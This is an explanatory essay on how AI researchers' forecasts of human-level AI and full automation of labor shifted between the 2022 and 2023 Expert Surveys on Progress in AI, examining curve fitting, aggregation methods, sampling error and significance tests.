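# How AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI moved between the 2022 and 2023 expert surveys

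## The two surveys and the numbers that moved

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything people can do, and what that would mean for humanity. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, surveying authors who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

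Respondents to the 2022 survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. On a related question, about when machines could take over every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts announced the result as a drop of "1-5 decades" in the expected time to human-level performance.

AI researchers may well have changed their minds because of the AI systems released between the surveys, but the two forecast dates alone aren't enough to establish this. A year such as 2047 is calculated in several steps from researchers' answers, and at least 2,040 of the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 cannot have answered in 2022, when there were only 738 respondents.

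### Two rounds of one survey

AI Impacts designed the 2022 survey as a rerun of the 2016 one. According to its results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues date the 2023 round from 5 to 24 October 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the peer-reviewed paper on both rounds. The first announcement emails went out on 5 October, and invitations followed on 11 October for a small pilot group and on 15 October for everyone else. The 2023 round therefore started about fourteen months after the 2022 round closed.

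In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to half of the researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it wrote to everyone who had published at those conferences and added four more venues, which explains most of the increase in respondents.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, apart from some new questions and some changes to their order and flow. The forecasts can be compared largely because the questions stayed so similar. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019, but they reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable.

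### What the respondents had to forecast

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI under two names. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, as with serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. A researcher who expects hospitals to keep employing surgeons for decades out of caution can therefore still give an early date if she thinks machines could do the work.

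Full automation of labor (FAOL) is about occupations instead of tasks. It is reached when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people can. The instructions about juries and feasibility are the same as for HLMI. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, the FAOL dates were more than sixty years later than the HLMI dates, although the two definitions seem to describe nearly the same world. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no participant had to reconcile the two answers.

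Each timing question also comes in two forms, and AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the probability that the event will happen within each of three time spans, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years.

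Under either framing, a respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three pairs, then averages the curves from both framings to get the aggregate forecast. The headline year is when that forecast reaches 50%.

### The headline years

Grace and colleagues give these years for the first three rounds:

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
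|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

AI Impacts gave each participant only a random selection of the questions, so each forecast is based on far fewer people's answers than the respondent totals suggest. The HLMI forecast is based on 461 answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, and the FAOL forecast on 202 and 774. The 2016 counts are 259 for HLMI and 97 for FAOL, including answers that later cleaning might have removed. The largest change in the table, 48 years, is in the FAOL forecast, which had the smaller of the two 2022 groups.

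The size and direction of the change also depend on which survey is the starting point. In three of the four rows, the 2022 survey has the latest date. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% year moved 14 years earlier for HLMI and 22 years earlier for FAOL, while both 10% years moved slightly later. More than half of the 48-year fall in FAOL's 50% year after 2022 therefore only reverses a rise between 2016 and 2022. HLMI's 50% year had barely moved over those six years, so its fall to 2047 is not a return to an earlier level.

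Forecasts for nearer milestones moved much less than those for the most distant and general events, which moved by decades. AI Impacts also asked about narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and 32 of these appeared in both surveys. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% year moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. Most of the tasks already had short forecasts, which left less room for a large change in years.

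The table includes the 2016 survey's date for a 50% chance of FAOL, which Grace and colleagues give as 2138 in their appendix and 2136 in the main text. The discrepancy doesn't affect the change from 2022 to 2023.

The 2022 forecast for HLMI circulates in two versions, 2059 and 2060. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first announced it as 37 years, or 2059. The results page gave the more precise figure of 36.6 years. When AI Impacts published the 2023 results, it gave the 2022 forecast as 2060, although no respondent had revised an answer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that small changes to the code and better data cleaning had shifted the aggregate slightly.

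Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth ESPAI round, still uses the older figure of 2059 for the 2022 survey. The fall to 2047 is twelve years from that figure and thirteen from the later one, 2060. The later figure is better because it comes from corrected processing of the same answers.

FAOL has only one 2022 figure, 2164, because AI Impacts had not yet combined those answers when it published the 2022 results. People who read about the survey in 2022 saw 2059 but no FAOL year. The 2164 figure became public with the 2023 results, which used it as the baseline for the drop in the forecast.

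Comparisons between the rounds can also confuse a calendar year with a horizon, the number of years from the survey to the event. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, while Grace and colleagues write of the same two rounds that the expected date moved only one year earlier. These statements are compatible because the horizon fell from 45 years to 37 while six years passed between the surveys. If a researcher keeps forecasting 2060, her horizon shortens by a year every year.

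The calendar year forecast for HLMI is the better measure of how much researchers changed their minds. It moved one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in the fourth round. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, with a 50% year of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Since this round didn't reverse the 2023 shift, that shift is less likely to have been a pure fluke, though this doesn't show what caused it.

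### From two dates to a change of mind

Descriptions of the 2023 result often treat the aggregate forecast as a direct measure of the field's beliefs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents expert surveys as a way to track changes in researchers' beliefs and describes the 2023 result as a "sharp shift", though it also lists framing effects and selection bias among the limits of such surveys. The trade outlet VentureBeat went further, telling readers that AI was accelerating so fast that even people in the field were "taken aback". AI Impacts' timing questions asked for years and probabilities, so they didn't measure surprise directly, and readers infer it from the change between rounds.

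Grace and colleagues are more guarded. They note that the 2023 survey followed "an eventful year of broad AI progress" and report that "a similar participant pool" expected human-level performance much sooner than before. The comparison depends partly on how similar the two pools were, and they mostly leave readers to decide whether the year's progress caused the shift.

Written out in full, the argument that new AI systems changed researchers' minds needs five premises.

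1. The aggregate forecast reflects what the respondents said. Nobody had to write down 2047; it is the point where an average of fitted curves crosses 50%. If the fitting or the averaging distorts the answers, some of the thirteen years could be a product of the calculation. "How individual answers become one year" goes through that calculation.

2. The difference between the rounds is larger than chance would produce. Researchers disagree enormously about these dates, so two samples from an unchanged field would still give somewhat different averages. A single person's answer may also be less settled than a precise number makes it look. This is the subject of "Sampling error and unstable individual answers".

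3. The wording of the questions did not produce the difference. Since AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant, a framing effect (a difference in answers that comes from how someone puts a question) cannot easily create a gap between the rounds by itself. It can, however, make the gap look larger or smaller, and thirteen years for one definition against 48 for the other is reason enough to check. "Asking for years or asking for probabilities" compares the two framings, and "All tasks or all occupations" compares HLMI with FAOL.

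4. The same population answered both times. If the people who replied in 2023 had always expected human-level AI sooner than those who replied in 2022, the average would fall without anyone changing their mind. This is a composition effect, and the four added venues are an obvious place to look for one. "Who answered in each year" takes up both the choice of venues and the question of who replied.

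5. Events between the surveys caused the difference. The usual candidates are ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the same months also brought widely publicised open letters about AI risk and the first serious moves towards regulation. A change that came from events between the two dates is a period effect, and showing that there was one would not yet show which event was responsible. "What happened between the two surveys" deals with the candidates.

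Some of these premises matter more to the conclusion than others. If the second is false, there is nothing left to explain. If the first or third is partly wrong, that would mainly change the size of the shift, which might be eight or eighteen years instead of thirteen, but in the same direction. If the fourth is false, the shift may not mean that researchers changed their minds, because an average can move even when no individual's forecast does.

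The fifth could fail even if the other four hold. In that case, researchers really would expect human-level AI sooner than before, but for some reason other than the new systems, or for several reasons that two surveys are not enough to separate. The section "How much of the shift holds up" therefore has separate conclusions about the size of the shift and its cause.

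## How individual answers become one year

The first premise is that the headline years reflect what the respondents said. Whether it holds depends on how AI Impacts cleans the answers, fits curves to them and averages the curves. Any of these steps could magnify a small difference between the rounds, or could have been done differently in each round.

### From three answers to a curve

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, redid the calculation from the raw 2023 answers with new code. Among the half of the sample given fixed probabilities, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%.

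Before fitting anything, Grace and colleagues removed answers that could not be right. A respondent who gives HLMI a 40% chance within 10 years and a 20% chance within 20 must have made a mistake, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Across all the timing questions, they dropped 555 of 17,793 answers for this reason in 2023 and 92 of 5,218 in 2022. They also dropped incomplete and non-numeric answers, and where someone had typed "2033" instead of a number of years, they changed it to 10. If no answer falls into two of these categories, the cleaning removed about 8% of answers in 2023 and 4% in 2022. That difference is unlikely to matter much unless the discarded answers leaned heavily one way.

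Turning each person's three remaining points into a continuous curve makes the answers comparable, because a curve has a value for every year. The fixed-years question covered 2032, 2042 and 2062 in the 2022 survey, but 2033, 2043 and 2063 in the 2023 survey. The other half of the sample gave years instead of probabilities, so the two halves' raw answers can't be averaged together.

AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution for this. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times, and two numbers pick out one member of the family: a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*), and the CDF, *F*(*t*), is the area under that density from zero up to *t*. For a respondent with the points (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), the software looks for the *k* and *θ* that make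 this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

The headline year is where the mean of everyone's *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5.

### Three invented respondents

Suppose only three people answer, and their answers lie exactly on the simplest gamma curves, those with *k* = 1. If a person's 50% answer is *m* years, the chance that HLMI has not arrived halves every *m* years, so their CDF is *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

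Asha expects HLMI soon and puts the 50% point at 10 years. Ben puts it at 30 years and Clara at 120. (To fit the curve, Ben would also have to put 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 100.) Their probabilities look like this:

| Years from now | Asha | Ben | Clara | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 6% | 25% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 11% | 41% |
| 30 | 88% | 50% | 16% | 51% |
| 60 | 98% | 75% | 29% | 68% |
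| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 44% | 78% |

The mean crosses 50% after 28.7 years, a figure none of the three gave. It is close to Ben's answer and far from 53 years, the average of the three 50% answers.

Now let one person at a time change an answer and keep the other two fixed:

| Change | Mean reaches 50% after |
|---|---|
| No change | 28.7 years |
| Ben moves from 30 to 20 years | 23.9 years |
| Clara moves from 120 to 60 years | 24.6 years |
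| Clara moves from 120 to 1,200 years | 35.8 years |
| Clara decides it will never happen | 37.2 years |

Moving Clara's forecast sixty years earlier changes the result by four years, and moving it more than a thousand years later changes the result by only seven. This is because the method averages probabilities, and the lowest probability she can contribute is zero. A ten-year change in Ben's forecast moves the result by almost five years, because his curve is steeper than Asha's or Clara's around the point where the mean crosses 50%.

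### Thirteen years in percentage points

The mean in the first table rises 51 percentage points in the first thirty years but only 16 in the next thirty, because by then Asha's curve is nearly at 100% and Clara's is still rising slowly. Averaging forecasts that differ this much produces a curve with a long flat stretch, where a small change in probability shifts the year a lot. The shift in years is roughly the change in probability divided by the slope of the curve. In the example, a change of one percentage point shifts the year by about 1.1 years where the mean crosses 50%, and by about six years where it crosses 80%.

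The real curve bends the same way. According to Adamczewski, the published 2023 forecast for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The rise from 20% to 50% takes 16 years, and the rise from 50% to 80% takes 63.

These three points can be used to estimate how much probability the thirteen years represent, by comparing the two surveys' forecasts for 2060. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by that year. For the 2023 forecast, a straight line between 2047 and 2110 gives 56%, which is probably too low because a flattening curve rises faster at the start of the interval than at the end. Extending the steeper stretch from before 2047 gives 74%, which is too high because it ignores the flattening. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of years from the survey suits a curve of this shape better and gives about 60%.

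This is an estimate from three published points, not a figure AI Impacts has reported, but the raw answers fit it reasonably well. The half of the 2023 sample asked about fixed numbers of years gave a mean probability of 55% for HLMI within 40 years, or by 2063, and the other half expected HLMI sooner.

The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. The same kind of interpolation puts it at about 40% in 2047, the year the 2023 curve reaches 50%. The two curves are therefore roughly ten percentage points apart in both 2047 and 2060. AI Impacts announced a thirteen-year drop, but it could equally have announced a rise from 50% to about 60% in the chance of HLMI by 2060. Both descriptions are accurate, though the second makes the change sound much smaller.

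Converting years to probabilities also changes how the other rows of the headline table compare. The 10% year for HLMI moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% year moved thirteen. But the curve is steep around the 10% year. The 2023 forecast gives HLMI about a 15% chance by 2029, around five percentage points more than the 2022 forecast did.

For FAOL the effect is the opposite. Adamczewski's figures for the published FAOL curve are 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. The paper gives 2116 for the 50% year, but six years is only about one percentage point on a curve this flat. Interpolated as before, the 2023 curve gives FAOL roughly a 56% or 57% chance by 2164, compared with 50% in 2022. Starting from 2116 makes the gap slightly smaller, a little under six points. These estimates are rougher than the ones for HLMI because the published points are so far apart. Still,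 the 48-year fall for FAOL doesn't look like a bigger change of opinion than the 13-year fall for HLMI, and it may be a smaller one.

### Calendar years and horizons

Measured as a horizon, the HLMI forecast fell by fourteen years between the rounds, from 38 to 24, against thirteen in calendar years. (A 2022 horizon of 37 years goes with the older figure of 2059.)

The surveys were about 1.2 years apart, so the horizon would have shortened by that much even if the forecast calendar year had not changed. Subtracting 1.2 from the fourteen years leaves 12.8 instead of 13, so rounding the gap to one year makes little difference here.

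The distinction matters more over longer gaps between surveys. Portfolio reports that the horizon for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. Eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed.

"No change" could also mean giving the same number of years in both surveys. People like round numbers, so a researcher who answered "20 years" in 2022 might write "20 years" again in 2023 out of habit, which would move her forecast from 2042 to 2043. If many respondents answer like this, the passage of time makes the headline year later, and the observed fall in that year slightly understates how much the answers changed. Under either meaning, the correction is about a year.

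### Poor fits that hardly matter

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters and each respondent supplies three points, so the curve usually can't pass through all of them. Adamczewski examined the fits and found the median acceptable, but he roughly estimated that more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%, a 777-fold change in the odds by Adamczewski's calculation.

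He blames the least-squares criterion for the worst of these. Squared error treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the curve. Moving someone from 50% to 55% barely alters what they said. Moving them from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of HLMI not having arrived from 6% to 1%, and the criterion counts the two errors as the same size. When the gamma can't match all three points, the software therefore tends to match two of them closely and give up on the third. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily:

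−Σ [*p* log *F*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *F*(*t*))]

He also tried replacing the gamma with "flexible" curves, which are built to pass through all three of a respondent's points. Their mathematics is proprietary because they come from a commercial tool he developed, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can check the results.

The log loss, the flexible curves and other standard families such as the Weibull distribution barely changed the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but he suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones. The location of the errors may partly explain it. In the bad fits he examined, the curve missed only the 10% or the 90% answer, and the headline year depends most on the middle of the curve.

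He tested only the 2023 data. But Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves to both rounds, so any bias from the fitting should affect both years similarly and largely cancel in the difference. The fitting could produce a substantial part of the thirteen years only if it distorted the 2022 answers far more than the 2023 ones, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

### Mean or median

The method of combining the curves is harder to defend. AI Impacts takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski calls this a reasonable option. He also considers several others and finds problems with nearly all of them.

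Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because years have no upper limit and a few very large answers dominate the average. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 sample, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years.

Some forecasting researchers recommend combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to confident predictions. Adamczewski's example compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% for both pairs, even though the lower forecasts differ tenfold, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% for the first pair to 1.0% for the second. However, a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents wrote 0% or 100%.

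Replacing extreme forecasts with milder ones can make the method usable, but the result then depends on which cutoffs the analyst chooses. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if the cutoffs were 10% and 90%. He considers those cutoffs severe, given that the survey explicitly asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

The remaining method, the median, takes the middle respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. Adamczewski uses it in his own headline forecast, which can't be compared with the 2047 forecast because it also merges HLMI with FAOL. He chose the median because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. He rates its numerical effect on the forecast as high and his confidence that it is an improvement as very low.

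The three invented respondents show where the effect appears. Their curves never cross, so the median curve is simply Ben's:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three | 7 years | 29 years | 112 years |
| Median of the three | 10 years | 30 years | 70 years |

Asha's forecast raises the mean in the early years and Clara's lowers it in the later ones. Neither affects the median, so the median curve starts lower than the mean curve and finishes higher. Adamczewski reports the same pattern for HLMI, for FAOL and for each occupation he plotted. In the example, the choice between mean and median makes little difference near the middle, where the curves cross, and that seems to be true of the survey as well. He says his preferred settings give a 50% year "very similar" to the published one when he applies them to HLMI and FAOL separately. For 2023, then, the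 choice of aggregation affects the early and late dates most.

Descriptions of the result often blur the two methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate", and Grace and colleagues write of the "median year". That year is the median of the averaged distribution, the year by which it gives a 50% chance, and not the middle researcher's answer. The difference matters for the claim about changed minds. If Clara alone revises her forecast, the mean moves but the median doesn't, so a fall in the mean could come from a modest change among many researchers or a large change among a minority.

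### When the answer is "never"

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" where the survey asked for a number of years. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, but in 2023 they used 100,000,000 years instead.

The change in procedure between the two rounds almost certainly didn't create a false shift, though such changes can. Grace and colleagues say their analysis was "insensitive to the value of this upper bound", and Clara's example shows why. Once her 50% point is 1,200 years away, replacing it with "never" moves the result by little more than a year, because her probability for the coming decades is already close to zero. The coding would be a serious problem if AI Impacts averaged years.

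Very few people gave such answers, at least about HLMI. Adamczewski reports a mean of 457,000 years for the 90% question. Grace and colleagues put the group at 875 people, so four entries of 100,000,000 would produce almost exactly that mean. The mean of 1,310 years for the 50% question is too low to include even one. A larger number can only make the 2023 forecast later, so any effect of the 2023 coding would have reduced the observed change.

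### Both rounds by another method

The best test of the first premise would be to apply the same alternative method to both rounds and see whether the gap remains. Adamczewski's report doesn't do this. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts' announcement of the report, describes it as covering the 2023 data, and AI Impacts' list of its surveys links to a reanalysis for 2023 but none for 2022. No published analysis appears to apply median aggregation to both rounds, so the size of the shift under that method is unknown. The mean and the median give similar 50% years for 2023, but they may have been further apart in 2022.

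The appendix to the survey paper contains a partial substitute. To test whether the change was larger than chance would explain, Grace and colleagues compared the raw 50% answers from the two rounds using trimmed means, which discard the highest and lowest answers before averaging the rest. This comparison does not depend on how "never" is treated, on the gamma fits, or on the averaging of probabilities. It covers only people in the fixed-probabilities framing.

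The trimmed mean for HLMI fell by 12.5 years between the surveys. Respondents forecast in years from the survey date, and the surveys were 1.2 years apart, so the predicted calendar date moved about 11.3 years earlier. For FAOL, the trimmed mean fell by 37.5 years, and the predicted date moved about 36 years earlier.

For HLMI, this comes close to the published thirteen years using a quite different method, which is good evidence that the curve fitting and averaging did not create the shift. The FAOL figure is about a quarter smaller than the published 48 years. The difference in method and the omission of the fixed-years respondents may each explain part of that gap, but the published figures don't separate the two. The 48-year figure is also less stable than the HLMI figure, because it comes from a part of the curve where one percentage point corresponds to several years.

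## Sampling error and unstable individual answers

Even if the calculation is sound, the thirteen-year difference for HLMI could be due to who happened to answer. Whether that is plausible depends on how far apart chance alone could put the average of 461 answers from 2022 and the average of 1,714 answers from 2023.

### Disagreement, sampling error and instability

People use the word "noise" for at least three different things in a survey like this one.

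Disagreement is the difference between researchers' opinions. If Asha expects HLMI in 10 years and Clara expects it in 120, they disagree, however carefully AI Impacts words the question. Sampling error is the gap between the average answer of the people who responded and the average answer the whole population would have given. If the 2022 sample had included too many people with late forecasts like Clara's, it would have produced too late a date. Instability is when a person answers the same question differently without having learned anything in between. For example, Ben might write "30 years" on Monday and "20 years" on Thursday.

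Adamczewski's summary of the raw 2023 answers gives an idea of the disagreement in the fixed-probabilities half of the sample:

| Chance of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |

The 15th percentile of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2030, and the 85th was 2073. This 43-year gap is more than three times the shift between the surveys, even though it excludes the most extreme 30% of answers. About one respondent in seven gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 15 years, which is sooner than the median respondent's date for a 50% chance. In the other half of the sample, who gave probabilities for fixed years, 15% put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or less, and another 15% put it at 95% or more.

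Respondents seem to be aware of this. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. Of these, 46% answered "a moderate amount" and another 10% answered "a lot".

Instability in individual answers is harder to measure than sampling error, because AI Impacts would have to ask the same people the same question twice within a few weeks, and it has published no such test. There are reasons to expect a fair amount of instability, though. Most of the figures in the table are round numbers, so someone who leans towards 25 years could easily write 20 on one day and 30 on another. Grace and colleagues estimate that respondents took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, and only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

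### What averaging removes

A simple model separates the three. Write each person's answer as

*answer* = *μ* + *d* + *e*

where *μ* is the population average, *d* is the distance between this person's settled opinion and that average, and *e* is the accidental part of today's answer. Disagreement is the spread of *d* across people, and instability is the spread of *e*. A single survey records only the total. An answer of 50 years could come from someone who firmly believes it or from someone who would usually say 30, so some of the spread in the table may be instability that looks like disagreement.

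If the accidents are independent of one another, the average of *n* answers has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of

√((*σ*_d² + *σ*_e²) / *n*)

where *σ*_d and *σ*_e are the standard deviations of *d* and *e*. Four times as many respondents therefore halve the standard error, whether the variation comes from disagreement or from instability. AI Impacts averages probabilities and not years, but the same rule applies to the averaged probability for any given year.

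Averaging this many answers almost eliminates the effect of individual instability. Suppose each person's answer fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20 years, which would be a lot when the median answer is 20 years. The fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 HLMI sample had 875 answers, so their average would fluctuate with a standard deviation of only 0.7 years, compared with 1.3 years for the roughly 230 people in the corresponding half of the 2022 sample.

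A larger sample doesn't reduce disagreement, because *σ*_d doesn't depend on *n*. If AI Impacts surveyed every researcher in the world, there would be no sampling error, but Asha's and Clara's answers would still be 110 years apart.

In their published chart, Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around each year's aggregate forecast. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 2023 survey had 3.7 times as many answers as the 2022 survey, so its band should be about half as wide even if opinions were just as scattered. The 2023 band is visibly thinner, and they warn in the caption against reading this as "respondents' predictions converging".

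Adamczewski thinks a chart should also show the range of individual opinion, and this is the recommendation he is most confident in. His own chart, which merges HLMI and FAOL, shades the middle half of respondents. For 2048, their probabilities run from 1% to 60%.

The smaller 2022 sample also limits how much the larger 2023 sample improves the comparison between rounds. The standard error of the change depends on the sum 1/461 + 1/1,714, and the 2022 sample contributes almost four fifths of it. Even with an unlimited number of respondents in 2023, the standard error would have been only about 11% smaller.

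Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. For example, a news story could make thousands of researchers unusually excited for two weeks, and no confidence interval would account for the effect. This is a bigger concern for the 2023 survey, which collected all its answers within two weeks, than for the 2022 survey, which stayed open for more than seven.

### A test that can cope with "never"

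The standard t-test, which compares two averages by dividing their difference by its standard error, would be useless here. A single answer of "never", counted as 100,000,000 years, adds about 114,000 years to the mean of 875 answers.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test instead, which makes the same comparison with trimmed means. In its usual form the statistic is

*T* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / √(*q*₁ + *q*₂), with *q* = (*n* − 1)*s*² / (*h*(*h* − 1))

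for each round. *M* is the trimmed mean, *n* is the number of answers and *h* is the number left after trimming. The variance *s*² is a "winsorized" one, meaning that the analyst replaces each trimmed answer with the nearest answer that survived and then calculates the variance in the ordinary way.

In an invented example, ten researchers answer 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 50 and 100 years, and "never". If "never" counts as 500 years, the ordinary mean is 76 years, and if it counts as 100,000,000 years, the mean is about ten million. Trimming 20% from each end removes 5, 8, 100 and "never", so "never" counts as a late answer but its exact value doesn't affect the result. The remaining six answers have a mean of 24 years. The variance calculation replaces 5 and 8 with 10, and 100 and "never" with 50, which gives the trimmed mean a standard error of 9.5 years.

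Grace and colleagues don't say what share of answers they trimmed. Trimming 20% at each end is conventional, but any ordinary level would have removed the few extreme answers. Adamczewski reports a mean of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL in 2023. About three "never" answers among the 390 or so people in that half of the sample would produce that mean.

Trimming hides changes in the most extreme answers. If a few sceptics had moved from 1,000 years to 200, the trimmed mean would not have changed. Here that is mostly an advantage, because a fall in the trimmed mean has to involve answers nearer the middle of the range.

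Forecasts in years are also lopsided, with a long tail of late answers, so the standard tables for *T* may be slightly off. Grace and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap version of the test. They shifted both sets of answers so that their trimmed means were equal, as they would be if nothing had changed. They then drew thousands of new samples from each set, with replacement, and recalculated *T* each time. The p-value is the share of these recalculated values at least as far from zero as the original *T*.

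| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the trimmed mean, 2022 to 2023 | 12.49 years | 37.54 years |
| 95% confidence interval | 7.58 to 17.39 years | 13.08 to 62.00 years |
| *T* | 4.96 | 2.84 |
| p-value | .0001 | .0052 |

The HLMI p-value is .0001 in the main text and 0 in the appendix. All the p-values in the appendix are multiples of .0002, which suggests that Grace and colleagues drew 5,000 artificial samples. If so, none of them matched the real HLMI difference, and 26 matched the real FAOL difference.

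These figures are falls in horizons, so they include the 1.2 years that passed between the surveys. Subtracting that leaves 11.3 years for HLMI (interval 6.4 to 16.2) and 36.3 years for FAOL (interval 11.9 to 60.8), with both intervals well above zero.

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the HLMI shift. The thirteen-year estimate is much less precise than it sounds, since a true shift of seven years would fit these answers about as well as one of sixteen.

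### Why FAOL is shakier

The FAOL result is weaker because about a hundred people supplied the tested answers in 2022 and opinion about FAOL is more scattered. In 2023, the 15th and 85th percentiles for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL were 20 and 200. The resulting interval for the change is so wide that the true fall could be a third of the published 48 years.

These answers also do not establish that the FAOL date fell further than the HLMI date. The two falls differ by 25 years. Dividing each fall by its *T* gives standard errors of 2.5 years for HLMI and 13.2 for FAOL. Different people answered the two questions, so these combine into a standard error of about 13.5 years for the difference. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 51 years.

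Grace and colleagues ran the test on 39 forecasts, most of them for single tasks and occupations. About two of 39 tests should come out below .05 by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about .0013, which the HLMI result meets and the FAOL result does not. That correction is arguably too strict for FAOL, because it was one of the survey's two headline questions and not a result the analysts picked out afterwards. The FAOL result easily passes a correction for two tests.

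The 2022 HLMI date is within a year of the 2016 one, which would be an odd coincidence if the 2022 sample had given unusually late dates by chance. The 2022 FAOL date, however, looks out of line because it is later than the date in any of the other three rounds. The 2016 FAOL date is based on only 97 answers, so the rise from 2016 to 2022 may be mostly sampling error. FAOL dates probably fell after 2022, but by less than 48 years.

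All of these tests cover only the fixed-probabilities half of each sample. For HLMI in 2023, they included 875 people and left out the 837 who answered in the fixed-years framing. The fixed-years framing leads people to give later dates, and their answers could have moved by a different amount. Grace and colleagues report no significance test for those answers or for the combined forecasts of 2060 and 2047.

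### The same people, asked twice

The tests compare two groups, but following the same individuals is a better way to find out whether people change their minds. It also removes the sampling error that comes from disagreement between respondents, which is probably the largest source of such error in the ESPAI comparison. When one person answers twice, both answers include her settled distance from the average, *d*, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The result is her change of opinion plus the accidental parts of the two answers.

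Researchers have recontacted ESPAI respondents once. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Of the 84 replies, 49 were usable for HLMI and could be matched to the same person's earlier answers. These 49 people saw the 2016 definition of HLMI again, in the same framing as before. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had recontacted respondents for a forecast of AI progress.

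The year by which the panel gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little more than three years, so the panel's horizon grew from about 46 years to about 57. Zhang and colleagues found that the change was not statistically significant at the 5% level, which they attributed to the panel's small size.

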